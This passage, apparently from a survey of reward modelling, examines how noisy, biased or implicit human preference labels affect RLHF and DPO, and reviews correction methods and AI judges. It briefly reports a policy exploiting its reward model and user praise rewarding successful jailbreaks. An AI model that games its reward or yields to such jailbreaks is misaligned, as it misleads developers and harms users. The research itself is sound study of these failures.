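Wu tested how label errors contribute to this. He trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels, had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used each reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. He then scored the picks with the reward model trained without swapped labels. The more labels he had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. But every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of the labels swapped, gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers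 to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

This experiment selected answers and didn't train a policy. The judge had also learned from HH-RLHF, so it shares any biases in the original labels.

### Experiments that add errors to labels

Wu's reward models also provide a check on the flip formula. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when he swapped 16% of the labels in a small model's training data and 33% in a larger one's. The formula predicts that the gap will halve at 19% for a pair with a 90% preference and at nearly 25% for a close pair, which roughly matches these results. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice.

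The experiment also found a connection between noise and bias. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, even though labels swapped at that rate contain no information about length or anything else. Noise can apparently weaken what the reward model learns about quality and leave it relying on surface features.

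Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the gap between their scores. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left most of it intact. He concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs, where people are most easily confused, are especially damaging. But he reversed every selected pair, whereas an annotator who can't tell two answers apart labels about half of such pairs correctly, which removes information without teaching the opposite preference.

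In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how labelling errors affect a trained policy. They tuned a small model with DPO on summaries and on dialogue. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the tuned model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the tuned model still won more than half of the comparisons, and with 50% it lost slightly more than it won.

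They compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips that were more common on close pairs, and random errors in the underlying scores. They found that all three did about the same damage and concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than the type. This holds only for the types they tried, none of which consistently favoured any kind of answer.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a systematic error. They tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on HH-RLHF and flipped labels either at random or so that shorter answers won. Without added flips, the model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. With 40% random flips it ranked 57.0% correctly, and with 40% length-based flips 52.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The random flips removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the length-based flips removed 85%. In theory, 40%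 random flips shouldn't change which answer the model ranks higher, so the loss from random flips comes from having limited data.

In one experiment, Cho and colleagues measured how label errors affect the quality of a model's answers, rather than its ranking of test pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate from about 32% to 25%.

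Not every consistent error is harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment with ratings that record which answer is better and by how much. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with clean data and 80.4% after the researchers randomised a quarter of the labels. When they instead shifted the ratings systematically, as happens when a rater uses the scale more strictly or generously than others, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

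### How noisy are real labels?

Developers need to know how many real labels are wrong, and in what way, to apply these results. Gao and colleagues cite a noise rate of 19% to 37% for human judgements on one benchmark, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF. Such rates can include disagreements over taste, since Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy if it differs from, for example, an expert's preference.

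The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF also can't be the rate of random flips across the whole dataset. If it were, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the test labels. But the model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the helpfulness labels matched 72.6% of the helpfulness labels in the test set. Either the estimate is too high, at least for those labels, or some of the supposed noise follows a pattern that a reward model can learn. The second is worse for users because tuning would strengthen the pattern.

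### When is noise harmless?

Noise does little lasting harm if it is equally common for all kinds of pairs, it affects well under half of the labels, and the developer has plenty of data. The first condition often fails. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones.

Noise that varies in this way can become a bias even if it never favours one side of a pair. Suppose that, with all else equal, annotators would choose the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time and the friendlier one 70% of the time. These preferences correspond to a reward of 1.39 for accuracy and 0.85 for friendliness. But accuracy is hard to check, so 30% of the labels are flipped on pairs that differ in accuracy, compared with 5% on pairs that differ in friendliness. The labels then favour the more accurate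 answer 62% of the time and the friendlier one 68% of the time, which reduces the fitted rewards to 0.49 for accuracy and 0.75 for friendliness. A reward model trained on these labels will score a friendly, inaccurate answer above an accurate, brusque one, although the annotators care more about accuracy.

Errors can also combine to reverse a preference that none of them would reverse alone. Suppose users would choose a careful answer over a confident one 70% of the time. The annotators come from a different group, who would choose it 60% of the time if confidence didn't sway them. With that difference alone, the careful answer still wins. It also wins, with 51%, if a confidence bonus of 0.8 is applied to the users' own preferences. With both errors, its share falls to 40% and it loses. If 20% of the labels are also flipped at random, its share rises to 44%.

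In that last case the flips make the mistake smaller. If the developer uses a loss that corrects for random flips, the share goes back to 40%. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tuned model would then favour the confident answer by about 52 to one, compared with 10 to one before the correction.

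## How far can the annotation process be repaired?

The simplest repair for random errors is to have several people label each pair. If everybody prefers the same answer but each annotator misclicks 20% of the time, the majority vote of five annotators is wrong only about 6% of the time. However, a developer with a fixed budget who collects five labels per pair instead of one can cover only a fifth as many pairs.

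How the developer combines the labels also matters. If 60% of people prefer an answer, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time, so a reward model trained on majority votes learns an exaggerated preference. Training on all five labels avoids this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large open-weight language model, describes another method. Five annotators labelled each pair, and the company averaged the three ratings that agreed most. If the ratings are 5, 4, 4, 1 and 1, this gives 4.3, while the average of all five is 3. The method protects against one careless annotator, but here it discards the ratings of two people who may have had good reasons to dislike the answer.

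### A loss that corrects for flips

Researchers have also tried to correct for errors during training, which needs no extra labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability e of being the wrong way round. They replace the usual loss L with

((1 − e) · L(stated order) − e · L(reversed order)) / (1 − 2e)

Write L₊ for the loss on the true order of the two answers and L₋ for the loss on the reverse. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and the corrected loss is ((1 − e)L₊ − eL₋) / (1 − 2e). With probability e the label is wrong, and L₊ and L₋ swap places. The average is therefore

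[(1 − e)²L₊ − e(1 − e)L₋ + e(1 − e)L₋ − e²L₊] / (1 − 2e)

The two L₋ terms cancel. Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the rest simplifies to L₊, the loss an error-free label would have given.

For example, if the model scores the better answer 1.10 higher, L₊ is 0.29 and L₋ is 1.39. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.08 for a correct label and 1.75 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.29, the same as L₊.

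The correction is right on average, but each label now affects the policy more. Ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their correction adds e / (1 − 2e) to that weight, where e is the fraction of labels that are flipped. This adds 0.33 at 20% flips and 2 at 40%. Flipped pairs get the extra weight too, so the method relies on having enough correct pairs to outweigh them.

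In their main test, they tuned a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the results with a separate sentiment model. The average score was 0.99 with clean labels, 0.88 with ordinary DPO on the flipped labels, and 0.99 with the corrected loss. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the average was 0.99 with clean labels, 0.78 with flipped labels, and 0.94 with the correction.

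These conditions were ideal because Chowdhury and colleagues had created the flips themselves, so they knew the rate, and had removed pairs in which the two reviews were almost equally good. For HH-RLHF, whose true rate nobody knows, they tried four values of e and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. The corrected loss then raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. But the held-out labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, so choosing e this way can't reveal a bias that both sets share.

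### When the flip rate is wrong

If a share q of the labels favours an answer, the corrected loss fits a preference of (q − e) / (1 − 2e). Suppose people prefer the answer 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, so that q is 74%. The result depends heavily on the rate the developer assumes:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
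| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% | No limit |

No gap between the two scores can produce a preference of 110%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and training pushes the scores apart until something else stops it. Overestimating the rate is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it.

Correcting with a single flip rate also fails when errors are more common on some kinds of pairs. In the earlier example, annotators care more about accuracy (80%) than friendliness (70%), but accuracy is harder to check, so the labels show 62% and 68%. Correcting both with the average flip rate of 17.5% gives 68% and 78%, which still ranks friendliness above accuracy. Any single rate below 50% would leave that order unchanged, because the formula always gives the larger observed share the larger corrected share.

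Correcting for flipped labels may have limited benefit even when every pair is equally likely to be flipped. *CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested random flip rates of up to 30% and found that corrections using a single rate for the whole dataset slowed the decline in performance but did not prevent it.

### Guessing which labels are wrong

A more ambitious approach estimates the reliability of each label separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of the two answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and the scores the model gives them to predict the chance that a label is flipped. If that chance is 50%, the pair has no effect on training. Above 50%, the method can treat the label as flipped.

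Xu and colleagues show that this leads to the right policy if the flip predictions are accurate. But the features they use to predict flips are the same whichever answer the annotator chose. The length features, for example, are the average of the two lengths and the size of the difference. So the method can learn that people make more mistakes when one answer is much longer, but not that those mistakes favour the longer answer.

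In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) compare each label with the model's own prediction. A label keeps its full weight if the model agrees with it or disagrees only mildly. It loses weight as the disagreement grows, and the algorithm can reverse it if the disagreement is very strong. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose. The model even beat one trained with DPO on the labels without added flips. This may be because those labels already contained errors, or because the method helps for reasons unrelated to flips.

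Luo and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what any such method can do with one label per pair. Imagine knowing exactly how strongly people prefer one answer, and then seeing a label for the other. It could be a misclick or a real minority choice. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, even the best possible guess about whether a label is flipped is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score gap))

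Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer the lower-reward answer 25% of the time when the reward gap is 1.10, and 10% of the time when it is 2.20. Finding every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of about ln n or larger. For 100,000 pairs this is 11.5, which means annotators would prefer the higher-reward answer 99.999% of the time, and few pairs of chatbot answers are that one-sided.

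The method also needs a starting model that is mostly right. Its objective stays the same if every label is reversed and every reliability estimate changes from w to 1 − w, so you can't tell from the labels alone which version is true. Luo and colleagues resolve this by starting from an ordinary DPO model. If that model has learned to favour confident answers, the labels it contradicts will often come from annotators who noticed mistakes in those answers.

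### Catching and paying careless annotators

Companies can also try to prevent careless labels. The usual check compares an annotator's labels with an expert's. Like OpenAI's screening test, this can penalise unusual taste. Liu and colleagues argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this problem makes expert checks inefficient for preference data, and they propose checking whether each annotator's labels are consistent with one another.

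Checking whether annotators repeat their own choices can detect random answering better than checking whether they agree with an expert. Suppose careful people split 75 to 25 on each of 20 test pairs. A careful annotator will match an expert on 12.5 pairs on average, and one who chooses at random will match on 10. Such counts typically vary by about two pairs by chance, so the test barely distinguishes the two annotators. If careful people repeat their own choices 90% of the time, they will match themselves on 18 pairs on average, while the random annotator will still match on 10.

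The next step is to pay annotators according to the result of the check. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how much the company loses by not observing quality perfectly. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay and 1/√(n log n) with a bonus, where n is the number of inspected labels. Inspecting four times as many labels cuts the loss to a quarter with rising pay and to a little under half with a bonus.

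Liu and colleagues also prove that no other kind of contract can shrink the loss faster than 1/n. Earlier work had found that a bonus was best, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues let effort vary continuously, which seems more realistic for someone deciding how closely to read an answer.

However, in their model a careless annotator chooses at random. A real annotator can pick the longer answer every time and still look consistent, and paying for consistency makes this shortcut more attractive. Adding test pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse would catch it, but only if someone anticipates the shortcut. A bonus must also exceed the earnings workers lose by working slowly, which are high where they earn nothing for tasks that run over time.

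### Better questions and trained annotators

The methods above assume that a careful annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build tests of this assumption, such as repeated and reworded items, into their datasets from the start, because analysts can't add them later.

An option such as "no preference" is easy to add, and it gives people who don't care an alternative to choosing by length or formatting. But it doesn't make the remaining preferences stable. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same". When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer as before in only 68% of cases, though in some of the other cases they may have changed to "about the same".

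A developer can also train annotators to judge each answer by a single score, which is how the reward model represents their preferences. For example, annotators could learn to give points for accuracy, subtract points for unnecessary length, and choose the answer with the higher total. A single score would then fit their labels much better.

Training of this kind can change labels a lot. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two people rated how well answers respected a particular user's preferences. Their agreement rose from a weighted kappa of 0.27 to 0.72 after calibration. With only 44 items, the plausible range for the second figure is 0.52 to 0.87, but the improvement is still large.

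Training annotators may change the preferences it is supposed to help measure. If two annotators agree more after training, they may understand the task better, or they may have adopted a shared convention that neither would have used alone. The reward model would become more accurate in both cases. A shared convention is fine if annotators are meant to apply the developer's standards, but if they are meant to represent users, the developer ends up measuring its own rule instead of users' preferences.

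### Reaching people the pool leaves out

Weighting can correct an unbalanced pool, as long as every group is in it. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators but only 40% of users prefer answer X. A developer who knows each annotator's group can count each label from the group that prefers X as half a label and each label from the other group as three. The weighted labels then match users' overall preference, but 1,000 of them are only as precise as 500 labels from a balanced pool. If a group has no annotators, weighting can't help, and the developer has to recruit some.

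Even perfect weights produce one reward for everybody, and the larger group usually wins. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead fits a separate reward model r_u for each group u and trains the policy to

maximise over π: min over u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

In other words, the policy should do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. This can cost the majority a lot. Suppose two groups give two answers these scores:

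| Group | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90% of users) | 10 | 4 |
| Minority (10% of users) | 1 | 5 |

Maximising the average score would give everyone X, with an average of 9.1. Ignoring the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF gives X 10% of the time and Y 90% of the time, so both groups average 4.6. The minority gains 3.6 points and the majority loses 5.4. People will disagree about whether that is fair.

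Preference labels also can't establish which group is worst off, because they reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to both of the minority's scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but MaxMin-RLHF would then give X 60% of the time instead of 10%. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge that the labels do not determine this constant. They make the groups' scores mathematically comparable by assuming a restricted form of reward function, but the choices provide no evidence that the comparison is right.

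Mukherjee and colleagues are more concerned with small minorities. The error of a reward model trained only on one group's labels shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has roughly ten times the error it would have if it supplied all of it. They repeated an experiment in which the majority preferred positive film reviews and the minority preferred short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Below that share, the policy was trained on a poor estimate of the minority's preferences.

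Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the MaxMin objective but calculates each group's reward as

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and answer. The matrix B combines these numbers into a few shared traits, such as clarity or politeness, and w_u lists the weights that group u gives to these traits. Everybody's labels help fit B, so a small group's labels mainly have to determine that group's few weights. Across tasks in sentiment, mathematics and dialogue, Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF, especially when the minority was small.

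This works best if the minority cares about the same things as everyone else, but to a different degree. If only the minority cares about some trait, the model still has to learn that trait from the minority's few labels. Both methods also need to know or guess which group each annotator belongs to, although people within a group often disagree.

Reward models for individuals avoid that last problem. A developer could fit the shared traits on many people's labels and then estimate a separate set of weights for each user. The majority would no longer have to give anything up for the minority, because each user could get a different answer. But annotators can't supply a particular user's weights, and other people's labels wouldn't offset that user's weaknesses, such as a liking for agreement.

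### AI judges

AI feedback is cheap and removes fatigue and misclicks. It can also make the standard explicit, because the developer writes down principles for the language model to apply. But the model can misinterpret those principles in a consistent way.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes an AI facilitator for group discussions that learned from an AI judge. The first judge agreed poorly with people (kappa 0.29), and one of the rules the facilitator learned from it was to step in after a fixed number of turns, which no human annotator had endorsed. The researchers then examined the disagreements and noticed that people considered how the discussion was going before they judged an intervention. After the researchers added this step to the judge's instructions, kappa rose to 0.70 on 50 decisions. The second figure is probably too high if the same decisions guided the revision,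 as the description suggests.

The revised judge matched an individual person's vote 66% of the time, while two people matched each other only 47% of the time. A judge can look better than a human on this measure just by always picking the majority's answer. If people split 80 to 20, such a judge agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree 68% of the time.

In *ProcessPrefBench*, the AI judge did worse than the human annotators. Its kappa with each of the two annotators was just over 0.5, while their kappa with each other was 0.72. It also marked 12 of 30 answers as having failed at the task, while the annotators marked 4 and 3. Because this error is so one-sided, collecting more judgements won't average it out.

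Checking that an LLM judge is right on average isn't enough. Suppose that when a judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, people prefer it 70% of the time. That average could hide a difference in style, with people preferring the first answer 60% of the time when it is formal and 80% when it is informal. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would then overvalue formality. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge can be calibrated in this sense and still move the fitted reward away from the one that reflects human preferences. The way a developer selects pairs for labelling can make this worse.

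Reflection AI's work on Beam shows how much human data a system with an AI judge still needs. The judge compared the policy's answers with fixed reference answers, using nine criteria that included correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Every two weeks, the company collected new human labels for the latest models' answers to 200 to 300 prompts and used them to recalibrate its judges. Reflection AI describes these labels as its main defence against a policy that raises its reward without pleasing people.

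Coverage had the most influence on people's choices early in training, and focus mattered more later. Reflection AI describes this as drifting preferences, but the annotators' values may not have changed. Early answers often left things out, so coverage could decide many comparisons. Once most answers were complete, the main difference may have been how much they rambled. In either case, a judge calibrated only on the early answers would have kept rewarding coverage after people had started choosing for other reasons.

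Recalibration didn't prevent every problem. In the first version of the training recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The company later switched to stronger judges and reference answers, fixed the exploits it had found, and penalized length because the reward model scored long answers too highly. The final judge predicted that Beam would beat a competing model, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters chose Beam in 56.3%. The company is reporting on its own product, but the close match suggests that fresh human labels can keep an AI judge in agreement with annotators. The match can't show whether those annotators agree with Beam's users.

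### Errors that leave no trace

A correction can only use information that the labels contain. When 74% of labels favour an answer, it might be that 90% of annotators prefer it and 20% of labels were flipped at random, or that 74% prefer it and none were flipped. Asking the same people again would separate these cases. If their preferences haven't changed, they would repeat their earlier choices 68% of the time in the first case and always in the second. Random error is therefore the easiest kind to repair, though repairing it well may require new labels.

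If annotators choose a confident answer 57% of the time, asking them again won't show whether they prefer it or missed its mistakes, because they would choose it again in either case. The same is true of the long, reassuring report on the failed backup, and an AI judge calibrated on such labels will learn to rate similar reports highly.

No loss function or reliability weight can recover the preferences of a group missing from the annotators, or how much is at stake for each person. A developer can recruit that group, hire experts to check claims, or ask people how much an answer matters to them. But if a user asks for help fixing a backup, for example, an outsider can only guess why, and the user is usually the first to find out whether the fix worked.

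## What do users' actions reveal, and what do they hide?

A user who asks an assistant why their backup keeps failing knows what the files are for, can test the fix, and is one of the people the assistant is meant to serve. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) call users the best experts on answers to their own questions.

That goes too far. People often ask because they don't know the answer, and, like the Chatbot Arena voters, they may reward answers that agree with their mistakes. Users do know what they want and, eventually, what happened, but a company can learn this only from what they do inside its product. If the backup works, the user may close the window, but if it fails, they may either complain or close the window just the same and call a technician.

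The table lists the main signals. The percentages of messages come from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The figure for thumbs comes from earlier work cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026).

| Signal | How common | What it can show | What else it can mean |
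|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1–3% of users | Approval of the whole answer | Approval of one part, or of the tone |
| Choice between two answers | Only when the service offers two | Which answer the user preferred | A quick click to get past the question |
| Praise in a message | 1.3% of messages | Satisfaction | Politeness |
| Same request again | 4.8% of messages | The answer missed something | The user wants more of the same |
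| Reworded request or correction | 26.5% of messages | What the user wanted changed | A new idea, or the user's own mistake |
| Edit | Depends on the product | Which words the user changed | Personal style, or a new purpose |
| Accepting or copying | Depends on the task | The answer was good enough to use | The user didn't check it |
| Leaving | Every conversation ends | Very little by itself | Success, or giving up |
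| Returning | Depends on the product | The service is useful overall | Habit, or no alternative |
| Reading behaviour | Every answer, if recorded | Which parts held attention | Confusing or long text |

Developers learn the most from corrections and edits, because these contain some of the answer the user wanted. A thumbs-down on the backup answer wouldn't show whether the user minded the length, the commands or the false claim of success. Developers can learn something about the service as a whole from whether users return, but it is hard to trace a return to any one answer.

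### What people type after an answer

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the follow-up messages in WildChat into four types. Of all user messages, 27.07% opened a conversation, 40.40% made new requests, 26.51% retried the same task with some feedback, 4.77% retried it without feedback, and 1.25% expressed praise. The researchers note that satisfied users often just end the conversation, which would help explain why praise is rare.

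The classifier saw the user's first request and the current one, but not the model's answer, which makes it hard to tell a complaint from curiosity. One user asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world, and then how different social classes there interpreted it. GPT-4o counted the second question as another attempt with feedback, though the user may have been happy with the first answer. When another user wrote "give me 20 more" after getting a list of summer camp themes, GPT-4o counted it as a repeat without feedback, but people also ask for more of something they like.

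Real corrections can be misleading too. A user asked for "a 2000 word essay", got one they thought too short, and objected, "i said 2000 + word", though they hadn't said that. The complaint still shows what they wanted, but they could have made it even if the model had followed the original request exactly.

After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were new attempts at the same request, with feedback on the previous answer. The average conversation has only 2.54 turns, so the long ones come from people who hadn't yet got what they wanted and were willing to keep trying. The 83% figure therefore doesn't show that answers get worse as conversations go on.

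Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and marked 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%) as feedback, compared with about 45% in Jin and colleagues' count. The sample is small, and the definitions differ, since Jin and colleagues treated a substantially reworded request as a new one. But a gap this large means that the frequency of feedback depends heavily on how it is defined.

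People can apply such a definition fairly consistently. Two readers agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did much worse when it had to label every message in a conversation. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but automatic detection is still likely to miss some complaints and mistake other messages for complaints.

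### Does one person's complaint help anyone else?

Even correctly identified praise can be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, a dataset from Chatbot Arena. Users tended to praise a model for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many praised answers came from jailbreak attempts, in which people used encouragement to get the model to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some successful jailbreaks.

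Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They took conversations in which a user was dissatisfied and had a stronger model write two new answers, one from the original request alone and one after also seeing the first answer and the complaint. On the LMSYS conversations, a reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint itself, and 19% of the time when it couldn't. Starting again from the request may have helped because the stronger model wasn't building on a weak answer.

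They also trained models on the new answers. Using the content of complaints improved performance on MT-Bench, a set of short, human-written test questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that this kind of feedback is a noisy learning signal.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. They planted errors in good answers to difficult questions. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A strong model asked to improve the answers repaired 86.3% of them without feedback and 95.6% with simulated feedback. For a smaller model, the feedback raised the share from 42.7% to 77.9%.

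Another language model then compared each pair of repairs. In the 205 cases where the strong model had fixed the error only with feedback, the judge preferred the correct answer just 54.6% of the time. This is good evidence that a user can notice errors that an AI judge misses, and that Liu and colleagues' reward model may have undervalued some genuine corrections. But the simulated user had been told what the error was, so the experiment can't show how often real users' complaints are right.

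Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations, and feedback raised the strong model's success rate from 70% to 89%. But a language model judged whether each answer had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed poorly with human readers (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). A new answer can also do what the user asked without being better, particularly if the user is wrong.

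Before this test, they removed complaints that applied only to the person who made them. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it should be vegan. That complaint can help the model answer the same person's later requests, but it shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and that the rest reflected the user's own preferences rather than a fault in the answer. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of its verdicts.

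### What does silence mean?

Most satisfied users never say so. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a company sees only whether somebody copied an answer. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a friendly conversation, even if they enjoyed it.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers of each kind:

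| | Factual | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 800 |
| Satisfied users who copy the answer | 300 | 40 |
| Satisfied users among those who don't copy | 300 of 700 (43%) | 760 of 960 (79%) |

If a developer counts every uncopied answer as a failure, factual answers appear to succeed 30% of the time and conversational ones 4%. Training on these labels would push a policy towards reference-style answers, even though users liked the conversations more. Assuming that the same share of users who didn't copy were satisfied in both cases doesn't solve the problem, because the right share is 43% for factual answers and 79% for conversational ones.

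For each answer, Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability y that the user liked it and the probability t that the user would copy it if they liked it. This gives four groups: people who liked the answer and copied it, people who liked it but weren't going to copy anything, people who disliked it but would have copied a better answer, and people who disliked it and wouldn't have copied a better one either. The company can't tell the last three groups apart, because none of them copied the answer.

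If nobody copied the answer, the probability that the user liked it is

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

For the factual answers, y is 0.6 and t is 0.5, which gives 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. The method then trains the reward model as if each uncopied factual answer were 43% liked and 57% disliked. It updates the estimate of t in a similar way, recalculates the groups, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that this recovers the right training objective if the group probabilities are correct. Those probabilities are hard to get right because the copy rate depends only on y multiplied by t. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of people like the answer and half of them copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. The copy rate for a single answer isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the method has to rely on patterns across many answers and on the model's assumptions. It also assumes that a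 copy always means approval, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is false when somebody misclicks. Someone might also copy the backup commands to ask a colleague whether they are safe.

Wang and colleagues simulated the missing feedback using three datasets of explicit ratings. They measured how well each reward model recovered the original ratings with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On UltraFeedback, treating silence as dislike scored 0.15, the best rival method 0.48 and ImplicitRM 0.52. On HelpSteer the scores were 0.12, 0.28 and 0.31. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating silence as dislike was largest when only 10% of satisfied users acted, which is closer to how rarely users click thumbs up or down. But no users copied anything in these experiments, so they don't show how well the method would separate approval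 from habit in a real product.

Another problem is that users differ in how often they give feedback. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them leave a rating, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users do. The company receives 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down for a service that nine in ten people like. ImplicitRM estimates t from only the prompt and the answer, so it could learn that people rarely copy poems, but not that one user copies everything and another never does.

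Filtering can make such a sample even less typical. For their training data, Jin and colleagues dropped non-English prompts, people with fewer than three conversations, and people who gave no meaningful feedback. These filters are sensible ways to find usable material, but the three-conversation minimum also removes anyone who tried the chatbot once and disliked it too much to return.

### Which users are paying attention?

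Asking users to choose between two answers avoids some of this ambiguity, since choosing one means rejecting the other. Pick-a-Pic, an early dataset of this kind from 2023, contains choices made by users of a web application that generated images from their descriptions. ChatGPT also occasionally shows users two answers to choose between. But users don't have to read both, and a company can't check users as it would check annotators. It doesn't choose their questions, so it can't include test items with known answers, and it can't easily ask users to judge the same pair again.

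Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often than somebody who clicks at random. They express this as

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 90%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 45 of 50 comparisons, a user with η = 0.5 picks it in about 35, and a random clicker picks it in about 25. If μ is 60%, the fully attentive user picks it only five more times than the random clicker on average, and each user's count typically varies by three or four by chance.

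An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts and from how attentiveness is distributed among users. It then updates the distribution with the new estimates and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. It doesn't use the content of the questions or answers, but it does require a value for μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 60% and a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) with μ = 100% both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to find μ, so the company would still rely on annotators to judge its users.

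This is a problem for users with unusual preferences. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose the stronger model writes long answers, and one user reads carefully and picks the weaker model's short answer 80% of the time. This user is clearly not clicking at random, but they get the lowest attentiveness score the formula allows, 0, and the company discards their choices. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading would get a high score.

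Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. Across four settings, filtering raised the tuned model's win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate stayed at 59% after filtering, but selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

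The method also has a drawback for users that the simulation doesn't include. In the main tests, the weaker model had 0.5 billion parameters, and an attentive judge preferred the stronger model's answer 98% of the time. A company that copied this design would have to show people an answer it knew to be poor to find out whether they were reading.

### Watching people read

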